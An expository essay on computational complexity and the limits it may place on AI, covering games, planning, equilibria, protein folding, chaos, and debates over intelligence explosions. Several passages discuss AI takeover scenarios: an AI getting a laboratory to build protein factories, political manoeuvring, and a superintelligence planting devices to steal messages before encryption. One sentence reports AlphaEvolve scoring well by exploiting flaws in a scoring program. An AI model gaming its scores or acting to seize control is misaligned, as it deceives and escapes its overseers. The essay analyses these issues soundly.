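Theorists study how the difficulty of a game grows with the size of its board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete for chess on n-by-n boards with more pieces. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under a rule that bans only immediate recapture, and later for checkers. No program can therefore solve any of these games in polynomial time on boards of every size. The exact complexity class is unknown for Go with superko, which bans repeating any earlier position. Othello on n-by-n boards is PSPACE-complete. It stays within PSPACE because a game lasts at most about n² moves.

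None of this proves that ordinary chess is hard, because ordinary chess is a single case, like R(5,5). Checkers belongs to the same class as chess when the board can grow, yet people have solved it on the ordinary board.

### Far stronger than people, but not perfect

Chess engines use backward induction without searching to the end of the game. They look some way ahead, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and work back from the estimates. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) says that a modern engine examines 10 to 100 million positions a second on an ordinary computer. Near the end of a game, an engine can instead use exact tables, which now cover every position with up to seven pieces. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, already had a table for five pieces, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

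Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, distinguish solving a game practically, by being the best player in the world, from solving it provably. Programs have solved chess and Go only in the practical sense. In July 2026 the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo two games to one, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six. Shin had said beforehand that it was "currently impossible" to win an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

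That match measures KataGo against people, and how far it falls short of perfect play is unknown. Earlier Go programs give some idea of how large such a gap can be. NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* cites an estimate that KataGo is two to three stones stronger than AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. If so, AlphaGo was at least two stones short of perfect play when it won.

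For chess positions with few pieces, the exact tables show every mistake. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) counts a move as an error if it worsens the result that perfect play would give, and finds that even the world's best players make such errors at a noticeable rate. For other positions, researchers look for single failures:

- Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, searched 60 million positions of one puzzle without finding a forced checkmate. It spent only 7.4 percent of the search on the right first move, as *Chess AI* (2021) reports.
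- ELF OpenGo, a very strong Go program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. Other researchers have trained opponents to exploit weaknesses in KataGo. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites both cases as reasons to compare such programs with exact proofs.
- A chess position without castling rights has the same value as its mirror image. If an engine rates the two differently, at least one rating is wrong, even if nobody knows which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests engines in this way.

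These failures prove that the programs aren't perfect, but don't show how often the programs make mistakes in ordinary games. lazygraduatestudent would not be surprised if a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy could not determine who wins from a random Go position, but points out that an AI system can beat people without working this out.

### Deciding without seeing everything

In Stratego, unlike chess, each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent which is which. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements (about 2¹¹⁰), too many for the world's AI chips to list in a year. A program called Ataraxos nevertheless beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer in July 2025, winning 15 of 20 games and losing one, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026).

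Many decisions involve hidden information but no opponent. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms but not the illness that causes them. Theorists model such decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the decision-maker knows all the probabilities but has only clues to the true state. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists solving POMDPs among the hard tasks an intelligent agent might face.

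Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 how much the difficulty of finding the best plan depends on what the planner can see. They considered problems with n possible states and at most n steps. If the planner always knows the true state, backward induction finds the best plan in polynomial time. If the planner sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete, since a plan is just a list of actions. With partial clues, it is PSPACE-complete. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem becomes uncomputable if there is no limit on the number of steps.

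Cooperation makes planning harder still. Suppose two robots search a building and cannot communicate. Each can act only on what it has seen, and its best action depends on what the other would do in every situation the other might be facing. A planner therefore cannot work out the best action for one situation at a time, as it could for a single robot. Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman proved in 2000 that this problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proof that the answer is yes in exponential time. Since NEXP contains EXPTIME, no polynomial method can exist, whether or not P equals NP.

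### Plans too long to write down

A complete plan must say what to do after every possible series of observations. Suppose a doctor chooses one of three treatments each day and then sees whether the patient has a fever. There is one decision on the first day, two possible situations on the second, four on the third, and so on. Over T days the plan needs

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1

entries. For ten days that is 1,023 entries, and with three treatments there are 3¹⁰²³, or about 10⁴⁸⁸, possible plans. For 100 days a single plan has about 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Even if someone told us the best plan, the world's AI chips would need a year just to write it out.

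Often a short rule can replace the list. If the doctor repeats the same test for a condition that does not change, only the numbers of positive and negative results matter. Over 30 days, that reduces about a billion situations to 465. But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, unless PSPACE is much smaller than theorists believe, some problems have no optimal plan that a program could follow using polynomial time and memory, however long its designers spent preparing it.

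### Finding an equilibrium

When several people with different interests choose at the same time, there may be no single best choice. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty scores with these probabilities:

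| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Shot goes left | 50% | 90% |
| Shot goes right | 80% | 60% |

If the kicker randomly shoots left one time in three, the chance of scoring is 70 percent whichever way the goalkeeper dives. If the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, the chance is also 70 percent whichever way the kicker shoots. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Linear programming finds such strategies in polynomial time for a payoff table of any size.

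That doesn't help with chess, because the table would need a row for every complete strategy. A game with only 100 positions and two choices at each has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies.

With more than two players, or when both players can gain, finding an equilibrium is harder, even when a table lists all the payoffs. John Nash proved in 1950 that an equilibrium always exists, so the difficulty is in finding it. In the 2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that this problem is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed the same for two players. PPAD is the class of problems that amount to finding another end of a path in an enormous network, given one end. The other end must exist, but the path may be exponentially long.

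Most theorists doubt that PPAD-complete problems have a polynomial method, but P ≠ NP would not be enough to rule one out. Approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching, are easier to find. If that amount is 1 percent of the largest payoff, a known method takes about n^(log n) steps for a two-player game with n choices each, up to a constant in the exponent, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential.

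### Settling for less than the best

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people usually decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, rather than look for the best one. He called this satisficing. Someone who wants a flat better than 90 percent of those on the market will view ten on average, if they view them in random order, but would have to view them all to find the best.

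Satisficing, or accepting a good enough answer, does not remove the difficulty if the standard is fixed in advance. For example, finding a traveling salesman tour no longer than a given limit, such as 12,345 miles, is NP-hard. Simon's version avoids this because people lower their standards when a search goes badly. But then we can no longer use the theory to predict how good the result will be or to decide how long to keep looking.

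In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that takes the computer into account. They asked for the best program that a given machine can run, rather than the best action, and called such a program bounded optimal. For a machine M in surroundings E, it is the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), the average score that M achieves when it runs l.

One of their examples was a machine that sorts letters arriving one per second. One program takes three seconds to read an address and is right 99 percent of the time, while another takes one second and is right 90 percent of the time. The slower program can read only a third of the letters, so it sorts 33 percent of all letters correctly, against 90 percent for the faster one. On a machine three times as fast, the slower program could read every letter, so it would be the better choice.

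A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. Finding it may be harder than the original problem, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits. Russell and Subramanian therefore also proposed a weaker standard. A program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program on the original machine, however complex the environment becomes.

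### When a small shortfall matters

How much is lost by missing the best answer depends on how answers are scored. A cipher key with one wrong bit is useless, but a delivery route 0.05 percent longer than the shortest uses only about 0.05 percent more fuel, and hardly anyone would pay for a year of computing to save that.

Chess has only three results, so a slightly worse move may leave the result unchanged or turn a win into a draw. The right move can also look terrible. Kharma and Schintke describe a proof for Go on a board of 12 points in a row. In it, Black fills a space that keeps three of its own stones alive. White captures them at once, but Black needs this sacrifice to win because it changes which positions can recur later.

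An opponent can also steer the game towards a program's weaknesses, so playing well on average does not protect the program. This matters only if the opponent can find those weaknesses. For example, overlooking a checkmate does not hurt Leela Chess Zero if its opponent overlooks it too.

In some games, an imperfect strategy can still lose very little to any opponent. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at Alberta computed such a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a standard bet per hand from it on average. They could measure this loss by computing the best possible counter-strategy, which nobody can do for a strong chess program.

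Perfect play may not be the best way to beat an imperfect opponent. Shin said of KataGo that "even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks", although a risky move might have led him into a mistake. Takizawa's Othello program has a similar limitation. It never loses, but it may still only draw after its opponent blunders.

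## From hard problems to limits on advanced AI

Programs play chess and Go far better than people without having solved either game, so a machine can outperform people at a problem that is too hard to solve exactly. Several people have nevertheless argued that hard problems imply limits on AI. The LessWrong commenter anonymousaisafety argued that an AI cannot replace experiments with calculation. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that an AI would not improve itself explosively. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argued that nobody can produce a human-like AI by machine learning.

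### Replacing experiments with simulation

The dispute about experiments began with a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a sufficiently advanced AI to kill everyone. In it, an AI designs proteins that assemble into microscopic factories, and gets a commercial laboratory to make them. Sokolsky objected in *Contra EY* that new technologies take years of trial and error, which the AI would have to carry out through people. But if the AI could simulate the world well enough, it could make its errors inside a computer. anonymousaisafety's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

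1. An AI that skips experiments has to predict exactly what its designs will do.
2. Exact prediction is often NP-hard or worse.
3. A computer made from the whole solar system could not solve NP-hard problems exactly within a human lifetime, even on "distressingly small inputs".
4. So the AI will still have to experiment.

The demand for exactness is questionable, since engineers rarely have exact predictions. They leave safety margins and choose designs whose behaviour they understand. anonymousaisafety accepts that approximations are useful, citing an Nvidia program that did a three-hour calculation in three seconds with 94 percent accuracy. An engineer could use it for daily work, but would still run the slow calculation before sending a circuit board to the factory, because a mistake at that stage causes weeks of delay.

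Another commenter replied that an AI does not need to solve every problem. If it can tell which cases are hard, it can avoid relying on them and prepare backup plans for the rest. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each works 94 percent of the time. The plan then works only 29 percent of the time. With two independent ways of doing each step, a step fails only 0.36 percent of the time, and the plan works 93 percent of the time.

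The backups have to be independent. If both rest on the same false belief about chemistry, they will probably fail together. The AI also has to observe the world, because it can't switch to a backup until it notices that a step has failed. Another commenter in the thread defended anonymousaisafety, saying that the argument was meant only to rebut the claim that an AI could avoid trial and error by simulating everything perfectly. The argument therefore has little bearing on an AI that plans well, watches what happens and adjusts.

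### Prediction and design

Predicting what will happen from a known state can be easier than designing something that will produce a desired result. Natural processes run forwards from one state to the next all the time, and as far as physicists know, none of them solves NP-hard problems quickly. Design works backwards from the result. If a program can quickly test each candidate design by simulating it, design has the same form as the problems in NP, and it can be NP-hard even when every simulation is easy.

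Forward simulation of quantum systems can still take a great deal of computing power and memory on an ordinary computer. A full description of n particles with two possible states each requires 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 50 particles, at 16 bytes per amplitude, that is about 18 petabytes, more than three times El Capitan's working memory. For 300 particles, just writing down the amplitudes would take more than the 2²⁹⁴ operations that a computer with the Sun's mass could perform in a year.

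A quantum computer would not need the list. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that it can simulate other quantum systems whose parts each interact with only a few others at a time, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the system's size. anonymousaisafety is right that quantum computers probably can't solve NP-hard problems quickly, but simulating matter is one of the few things they should do far better than ordinary computers.

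### Protein folding

Both sides used protein folding as their example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the passage that *Contra EY* quotes, Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could predict these shapes without planet-sized supercomputers.

The proof behind the critics' question concerns a simplified model of protein folding. Each amino acid becomes a bead that either avoids water or doesn't, and the chain lies on a three-dimensional grid, with consecutive beads on adjacent grid points. The best fold puts the most pairs of water-avoiding beads next to each other, not counting pairs that are neighbours along the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard. A chain of 100 beads has about 10⁶⁷ possible shapes, so even the Sun-powered computer,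 which can perform 4 × 10⁵⁴ erasures a year, could not check them all.

Real proteins don't check every possible fold either, and many fold in less than a second. They can do this without solving an NP-hard problem because they don't have to reach the best fold, only one that is stable enough. Some proteins have another stable shape that they normally never reach, and prion diseases occur when they do. Evolution has also favoured chains that fold reliably, because a chain that folds differently each time is usually no use to a cell. If changing one amino acid generally scrambled the whole shape, as changing one letter scrambles the output of a good cipher, evolution could not have improved proteins one mutation at a time.

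The hardness proof covers every possible chain, but living things use only a small selection that fold unusually well. Even in the grid model, a program by Rolf Backofen and Sebastian Will has found provably best folds for many chains of more than 100 beads.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, exploits regularities in real proteins. It learned from proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured. It does not simulate folding or prove that its answer is right. In a blind test in 2020, it typically placed a protein's backbone to within about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

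Sokolsky pointed out in 2022 that AlphaFold gave only one shape for each protein, although proteins move, and that it left out metals and other small molecules. Part of this is out of date, since AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with one another, DNA and small molecules. But it still usually gives a static shape, and it can wrongly predict orderly structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape.

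Other researchers have found errors that are harder to spot. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the 2020 version of AlphaFold with laboratory measurements and found substantial errors in about a tenth of even its most confident predictions. Matthew Masters and colleagues altered proteins on the computer so that a drug should no longer bind to them. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often put the drug in the same place anyway, which suggests they had partly memorised where drugs go.

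A reader of *Contra EY* replied that an AI would avoid proteins that are hard to predict. It could build a design from many simple parts instead of a few complicated ones, which would make the design larger but easier to predict. Protein designers already do something similar. BindCraft, a program published in 2025, uses AlphaFold to design proteins that stick to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 percent of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. At 10 percent, testing 22 designs gives a 90 percent chance that at least one works. Designers still have to experiment, as anonymousaisafety expected, but sometimes a couple of dozen tests are enough.

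### Chaos and the price of a longer forecast

Some systems are hard to predict even when every step is easy to compute. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. If we know the starting number to 50 binary digits, we can follow it for 50 steps. After that, we know nothing about where it is. Following it for another 50 steps would require 50 more digits, which means measuring the starting number about 10¹⁵ (2⁵⁰) times as precisely.

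A system is chaotic if small errors grow in this way, multiplying by a fixed factor in each period. The solar system is an example. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million. Each further 10 million years of forecast therefore needs ten times the precision. To double the forecast to 200 million years, astronomers would have to know the Earth's current position to within about a nanometre.

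More computing does not solve this. Calculating with 100 digits instead of 50 takes only a few times as much computation, so a desktop could do it. But the measurement has to improve exponentially, and none of the one-year budgets helps with that.

Weather forecasting shows how much AI can gain within such a limit. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast could make a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, and it beat the leading conventional system on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested. It learned from past weather instead of simulating the air in finer detail. Meteorologists still think day-by-day forecasts cannot reach much beyond two weeks, because small errors in any measurement of the atmosphere grow too fast.

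In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes a reply that Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. If errors double every day, a 30-day forecast needs a starting measurement about a billion times as precise as the forecast itself. Someone who can measure and correct the system every day needs measurements only twice as precise as the forecast.

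Controlling a system requires some means of acting on it, which nobody yet has for the weather. lazygraduatestudent also doubts that an AI could accurately predict how the world would respond to its political manoeuvres. anonymousaisafety makes a similar point about "psychohistory", the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's novels that forecasts the behaviour of whole societies. Branwen answers that if an AI can't predict or control a chaotic system, people can hardly use it to protect themselves.

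### How small are the inputs?

The claim about "distressingly small inputs" is true of brute force. The Sun-powered computer could handle 45 cities in a year by checking every round trip, and running it for an 80-year lifetime would add only one more. But ordinary processors have found the shortest tour of 81,998 bars, and proved that it is the shortest, in 44 CPU years.

Other NP-hard problems fit the claim better. Solvers have proved that random 3-SAT instances near the threshold with up to 700 variables have no solution, in about 2⁵¹ steps. If the number of steps keeps growing at the same rate, the Sun-powered computer would reach only about 2,500 variables in a year. But the claim is false of NP-hard problems in general, so anyone who relies on it has to show that the prediction in question is more like random 3-SAT than the tour of the bars.

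An AI can't count on simulating everything, so it will need some experiments, but complexity theory doesn't establish how many or how long they will take. Sokolsky estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour. He bases this on the history of inventions such as the aeroplane and mRNA vaccines, not on complexity theory.

### Designing a better mind

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to improve its own design repeatedly, using the abilities it gains each time to make the next improvement faster. Naam thinks the improvements would soon shrink, because interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, and chemistry is still hard. Exact calculations are impractical for more than a few electrons, and even the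 fastest and least accurate approximations require work that grows as N².

By analogy, he supposes that designing a mind of intelligence N is an N² problem. In the first version of the essay, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70 percent as intelligent as itself. That can't be right, since a better designer should at least match the team's result. He had divided by the square root of two instead of multiplying, as ChickenOfDoom, Drachefly and others discuss in an online thread.

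In the corrected version, the first AI designs a successor √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40 percent. The next factor is the square root of √2, a gain of about 19 percent. If the original team has an intelligence of 1, the successive AIs have 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, approaching 4. The successors therefore never exceed twice the first AI's intelligence.

The same numbers result if every designer starts from scratch and has the same amount of time. This is an odd assumption, because an AI could build on the previous design and keep working. Suppose reaching level x takes x² units of work in total, and an AI at level x does x units a month. Going from level x to level x + 1 then takes (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1 units of work, or slightly over two months at any level, so the AI keeps improving at a nearly steady rate without an explosion or a ceiling.

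The result changes again if more intelligent AIs also get more computers, or if the difficulty is exponential:

| Work to reach level x | Work done in a month at level x | Time from level 10 to 11 | Time from level 20 to 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | x | 2.1 months | 2.05 months |
| x² | x² | 6 days | 3 days |
| 2ˣ | x | 8.5 years | 4,400 years |

In the second row, the difficulty is still N², but progress keeps accelerating because the resources grow as fast as the total work. Branwen makes the same objection to Naam's calculation, which holds the amount of computing fixed even though an AI that needed more could try to get more.

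Naam cites Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors that then help design the next ones. For decades this produced steady doublings rather than an explosion. According to figures that *Contra EY* takes from a 2018 economics paper, those doublings came to require 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. This suggests that the difficulty grows, but that growing resources can keep pace for a long time.

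Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth, or how to measure intelligence in units that would settle it. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an explosion rest on growth assumptions with too little support. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover explosions, cases where progress speeds up by some multiple, and cases where the gains soon taper off. lazygraduatestudent thinks that even an AI as capable as a person might be bad at designing AI. If people took 50 years to build it, it might take another 100 to improve its own design by a factor of two.

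### From hard tasks to small effects

Branwen fills in the steps that would lead from hard problems to the conclusion that AI won't matter much:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger one brings only a slightly greater reward.
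5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent makes little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So AI will make little difference.

Naam does not go this far. He expects no intelligence explosion, but he thinks digital minds with human-level reasoning would be "a big deal". Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the premises.

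Branwen responds to the claim that most tasks are hard by pointing out that we can often change the task. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. A commenter on *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* adds that a language model can call a specialized program to find the best way to pack a suitcase, instead of working it out itself. The article mostly agrees with Branwen and describes complexity as a "soft limit".

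lazygraduatestudent replies that some tasks are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that nobody can always get round them. Cryptography is an example. If people used simple devices that did nothing but edit and encrypt text, even a superintelligence probably couldn't read their messages in transit. Branwen answers that it could steal the message before encryption, for instance by planting a device or listening to the keyboard. lazygraduatestudent counters that an AI which needs physical access is not omnipotent, and that people would then know what to guard. Both are right about different things. A cipher can force an attacker to abandon brute force, but it cannot protect a badly guarded computer.

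The claim that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems is true when all the agents use the same exponential method. With a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, going from a desktop to a Sun-powered computer raises the largest n only from 65 to 181. Branwen suggests that faster programs and more hardware could double the size of the problem or more, but with such a method, doubling n squares the number of steps. His case is much stronger when one agent has a better method, such as Held–Karp instead of brute force. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also quotes Scott Aaronson's related point that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers, and that robots could defeat us with imperfect heuristics as long as theirs were better than ours.

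Small advantages can also bring large rewards. Branwen cites an estimate that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning with each move. A program that loses less will nearly always beat them, even if it doesn't play perfectly. He also compares brains to show that extra neurons can have large effects even when they seem to bring diminishing returns. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times as good at catching mice. People have 113 times as many as a cat and have had a large effect on the world.

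Advantages also build up over time. Branwen uses chess ratings to calculate that the 2016 program Komodo would score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win a best-of-five match 99.8 percent of the time. Anyone with enough hardware can also copy a program as often as they like, whereas a Go champion needs at least 15 years of training. Copies help most with work that splits into independent parts.

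Together, these objections defeat the conclusion that AI will make little difference. They don't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, because progress in designing AI could still be slow even with better heuristics, small advantages and many copies.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-like intelligence. If they are right, there is no need to ask what such an AI would do next. They begin by defining a problem called AI-by-Learning. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) describes this problem and then criticises the proof.

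A learner can draw any number of examples of situations and what people did in them. It must find a program, within a given length limit, that behaves like a person in new situations. The standard is very low. The program's behaviour only has to count as human-like slightly more often than random behaviour would, by a margin such as 1/n² or 1/n¹⁰, where n is the size of the situation. The learner is also allowed to fail most of the time.

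The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We get examples from an unknown source, with a promise that either some short program predicts the source perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and we have to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions. A fast learner would make it easy, because we could run the learner and test its program on new examples. If the program beat guessing, the source would be predictable, and otherwise it almost certainly would not. So no fast learner can work for every source.

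A learner that could predict every predictable source would be able to break AES. Suppose the examples are random blocks of text, each paired with the first bit of its AES encryption under one secret key. A short program containing AES and the key predicts that bit perfectly. But nobody knows how to find such a program from examples, or even how to do noticeably better than random guessing.

Guerzhoy objects that the proof assumes, without justification, that examples of human behaviour could come from any source, including one like AES. Hirahara's theorem rules out a learner that works for every source, but human behaviour is one particular kind of source and may be among the easier ones. The mistake is like concluding that ordinary chess must be hard because chess on boards of every size is EXPTIME-complete.

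Guerzhoy also describes two barriers to repairing the proof. A repair would need a precise definition of "human-like", so that the theorem is about human behaviour rather than sources in general. It would also have to account for the biases of real learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others. Anyone trying to prove that human behaviour is easy to learn faces the same barriers, so his reply leaves the question open.

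Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes the objection less formally. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that even a 15-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, roughly the number you get from 900 words with two choices for each. Gyges replies that almost all possible conversations are nonsense, and that sensible ones resemble one another. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument would also imply that autocorrect on a phone should do no better than chance, because it too has far more possible inputs than anyone could check.

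Gyges compares this with a creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein among so many useless ones. Evolution did not pick proteins at random, and working proteins are often similar. The proteins our eyes use to detect red and green are about 96 percent identical, so one could have evolved from a copy of the other.

The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt had earlier raised the same difficulty about programs. He imagined a library of every program up to some enormous length, which would presumably include a superintelligent one, but exhaustive search would never find it. Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, agrees that exhaustive search would fail but replies that the library has structure, without which nobody could write useful programs and evolution could not have found the human brain.

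Husfeldt accepted that evolution followed some path of small improvements, but he doubted that people knew how to follow one and thought machine learning was an unlikely route. Machine learning has since produced AlphaFold, KataGo and the language models that help mathematicians with proofs. These results show that people can search this library by much better methods than trying every book, though they don't prove that machine learning will lead to a superintelligence.

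### Better methods from AI systems

If better methods make hard problems less of a limit on AI systems, it matters whether the systems can find such methods themselves. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, doubted that they could. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him arguing that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who work on the hardest ones need never fear running out of work. But those problems are hard for people too, and AI systems have recently begun to contribute to solving them.

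One example is an algorithm for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. A 48-multiplication method has 2,304 coefficients, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁰⁹⁹ candidates. AlphaEvolve avoided trying them all by improving a program that starts with rough coefficients and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error.

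Anyone can check the result by confirming that the coefficients satisfy 4,096 equations. The first version used complex numbers, but other mathematicians soon found one that doesn't. The gain is modest, about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method when both are applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of 1,024-by-1,024 matrices.

Google also reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve saves 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing capacity, a figure outsiders cannot check. The saving is worth a great deal of money, but it adds only 0.01 to the exponent of a one-year budget. Terence Tao and three colleagues, two of them at DeepMind, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. It sometimes found candidates that scored well only because of a flaw in the scoring program.

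AI systems have improved SAT solvers too. Cunxi Yu and colleagues at Nvidia had language models rewrite whole solvers, starting from entries in the 2024 SAT Competition. In a comparison the team ran itself after the 2025 competition, the new versions solved more of that competition's instances than the winner did. Haken's proof about 31 guests and 30 chairs still applies to any solver that only learns from contradictions, however well an AI tunes it.

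In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 pure mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, which outsiders can recheck on their own computers, though someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians have to read those arguments to check them.

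These gains came from better algorithms and proofs, as did the AI results on Ramsey numbers, and none required checking more than a tiny fraction of the possible candidates. Their practical value varies widely. A slightly faster way to multiply matrices can save work immediately. The new methods for 3-SAT refute a famous conjecture but will never help with any instance small enough to write down.

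### An AI with a year to work

For an AI with a one-year deadline, the important difference is between limits on every possible method and limits on one way of working:

| Limit | What it applies to | What an AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2²⁹⁴ operations with the Sun's whole mass | Every method | Find a method that needs fewer |
| More than 10¹²⁵ gates to decide every statement of up to 610 symbols | Every method | Decide some of the statements |
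| Growth of errors in chaotic systems | Every forecast from imprecise measurements | Measure again and correct the course |
| 2²⁵⁶ keys to try | Brute force | Steal the key, or look for a flaw in the cipher |
| Exponentially long proofs about guests and chairs | Solvers that only learn from contradictions | Count |
| The theorem about AI-by-Learning | Learners that must work for every predictable source | Learn from sources with more structure |

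Most famous hard problems, including finding the shortest round trip, are not known to belong to either group. If P ≠ NP, no AI, however intelligent, can solve every large instance of them in polynomial time. An AI could still solve many instances exactly, or find answers good enough for its purpose.

If the AI needs experiments, the time they take may limit it more than any of these. In a comment that *Contra EY* quotes, anonymousaisafety estimates that turning raw materials into finished computer chips takes about 14 to 24 weeks, even with the right machinery in place. An AI that had to test each chip design before starting the next could complete only two or three rounds a year. It could test many designs in each round and might find ways to speed up production, but faster calculation alone would not shorten the wait for chips.
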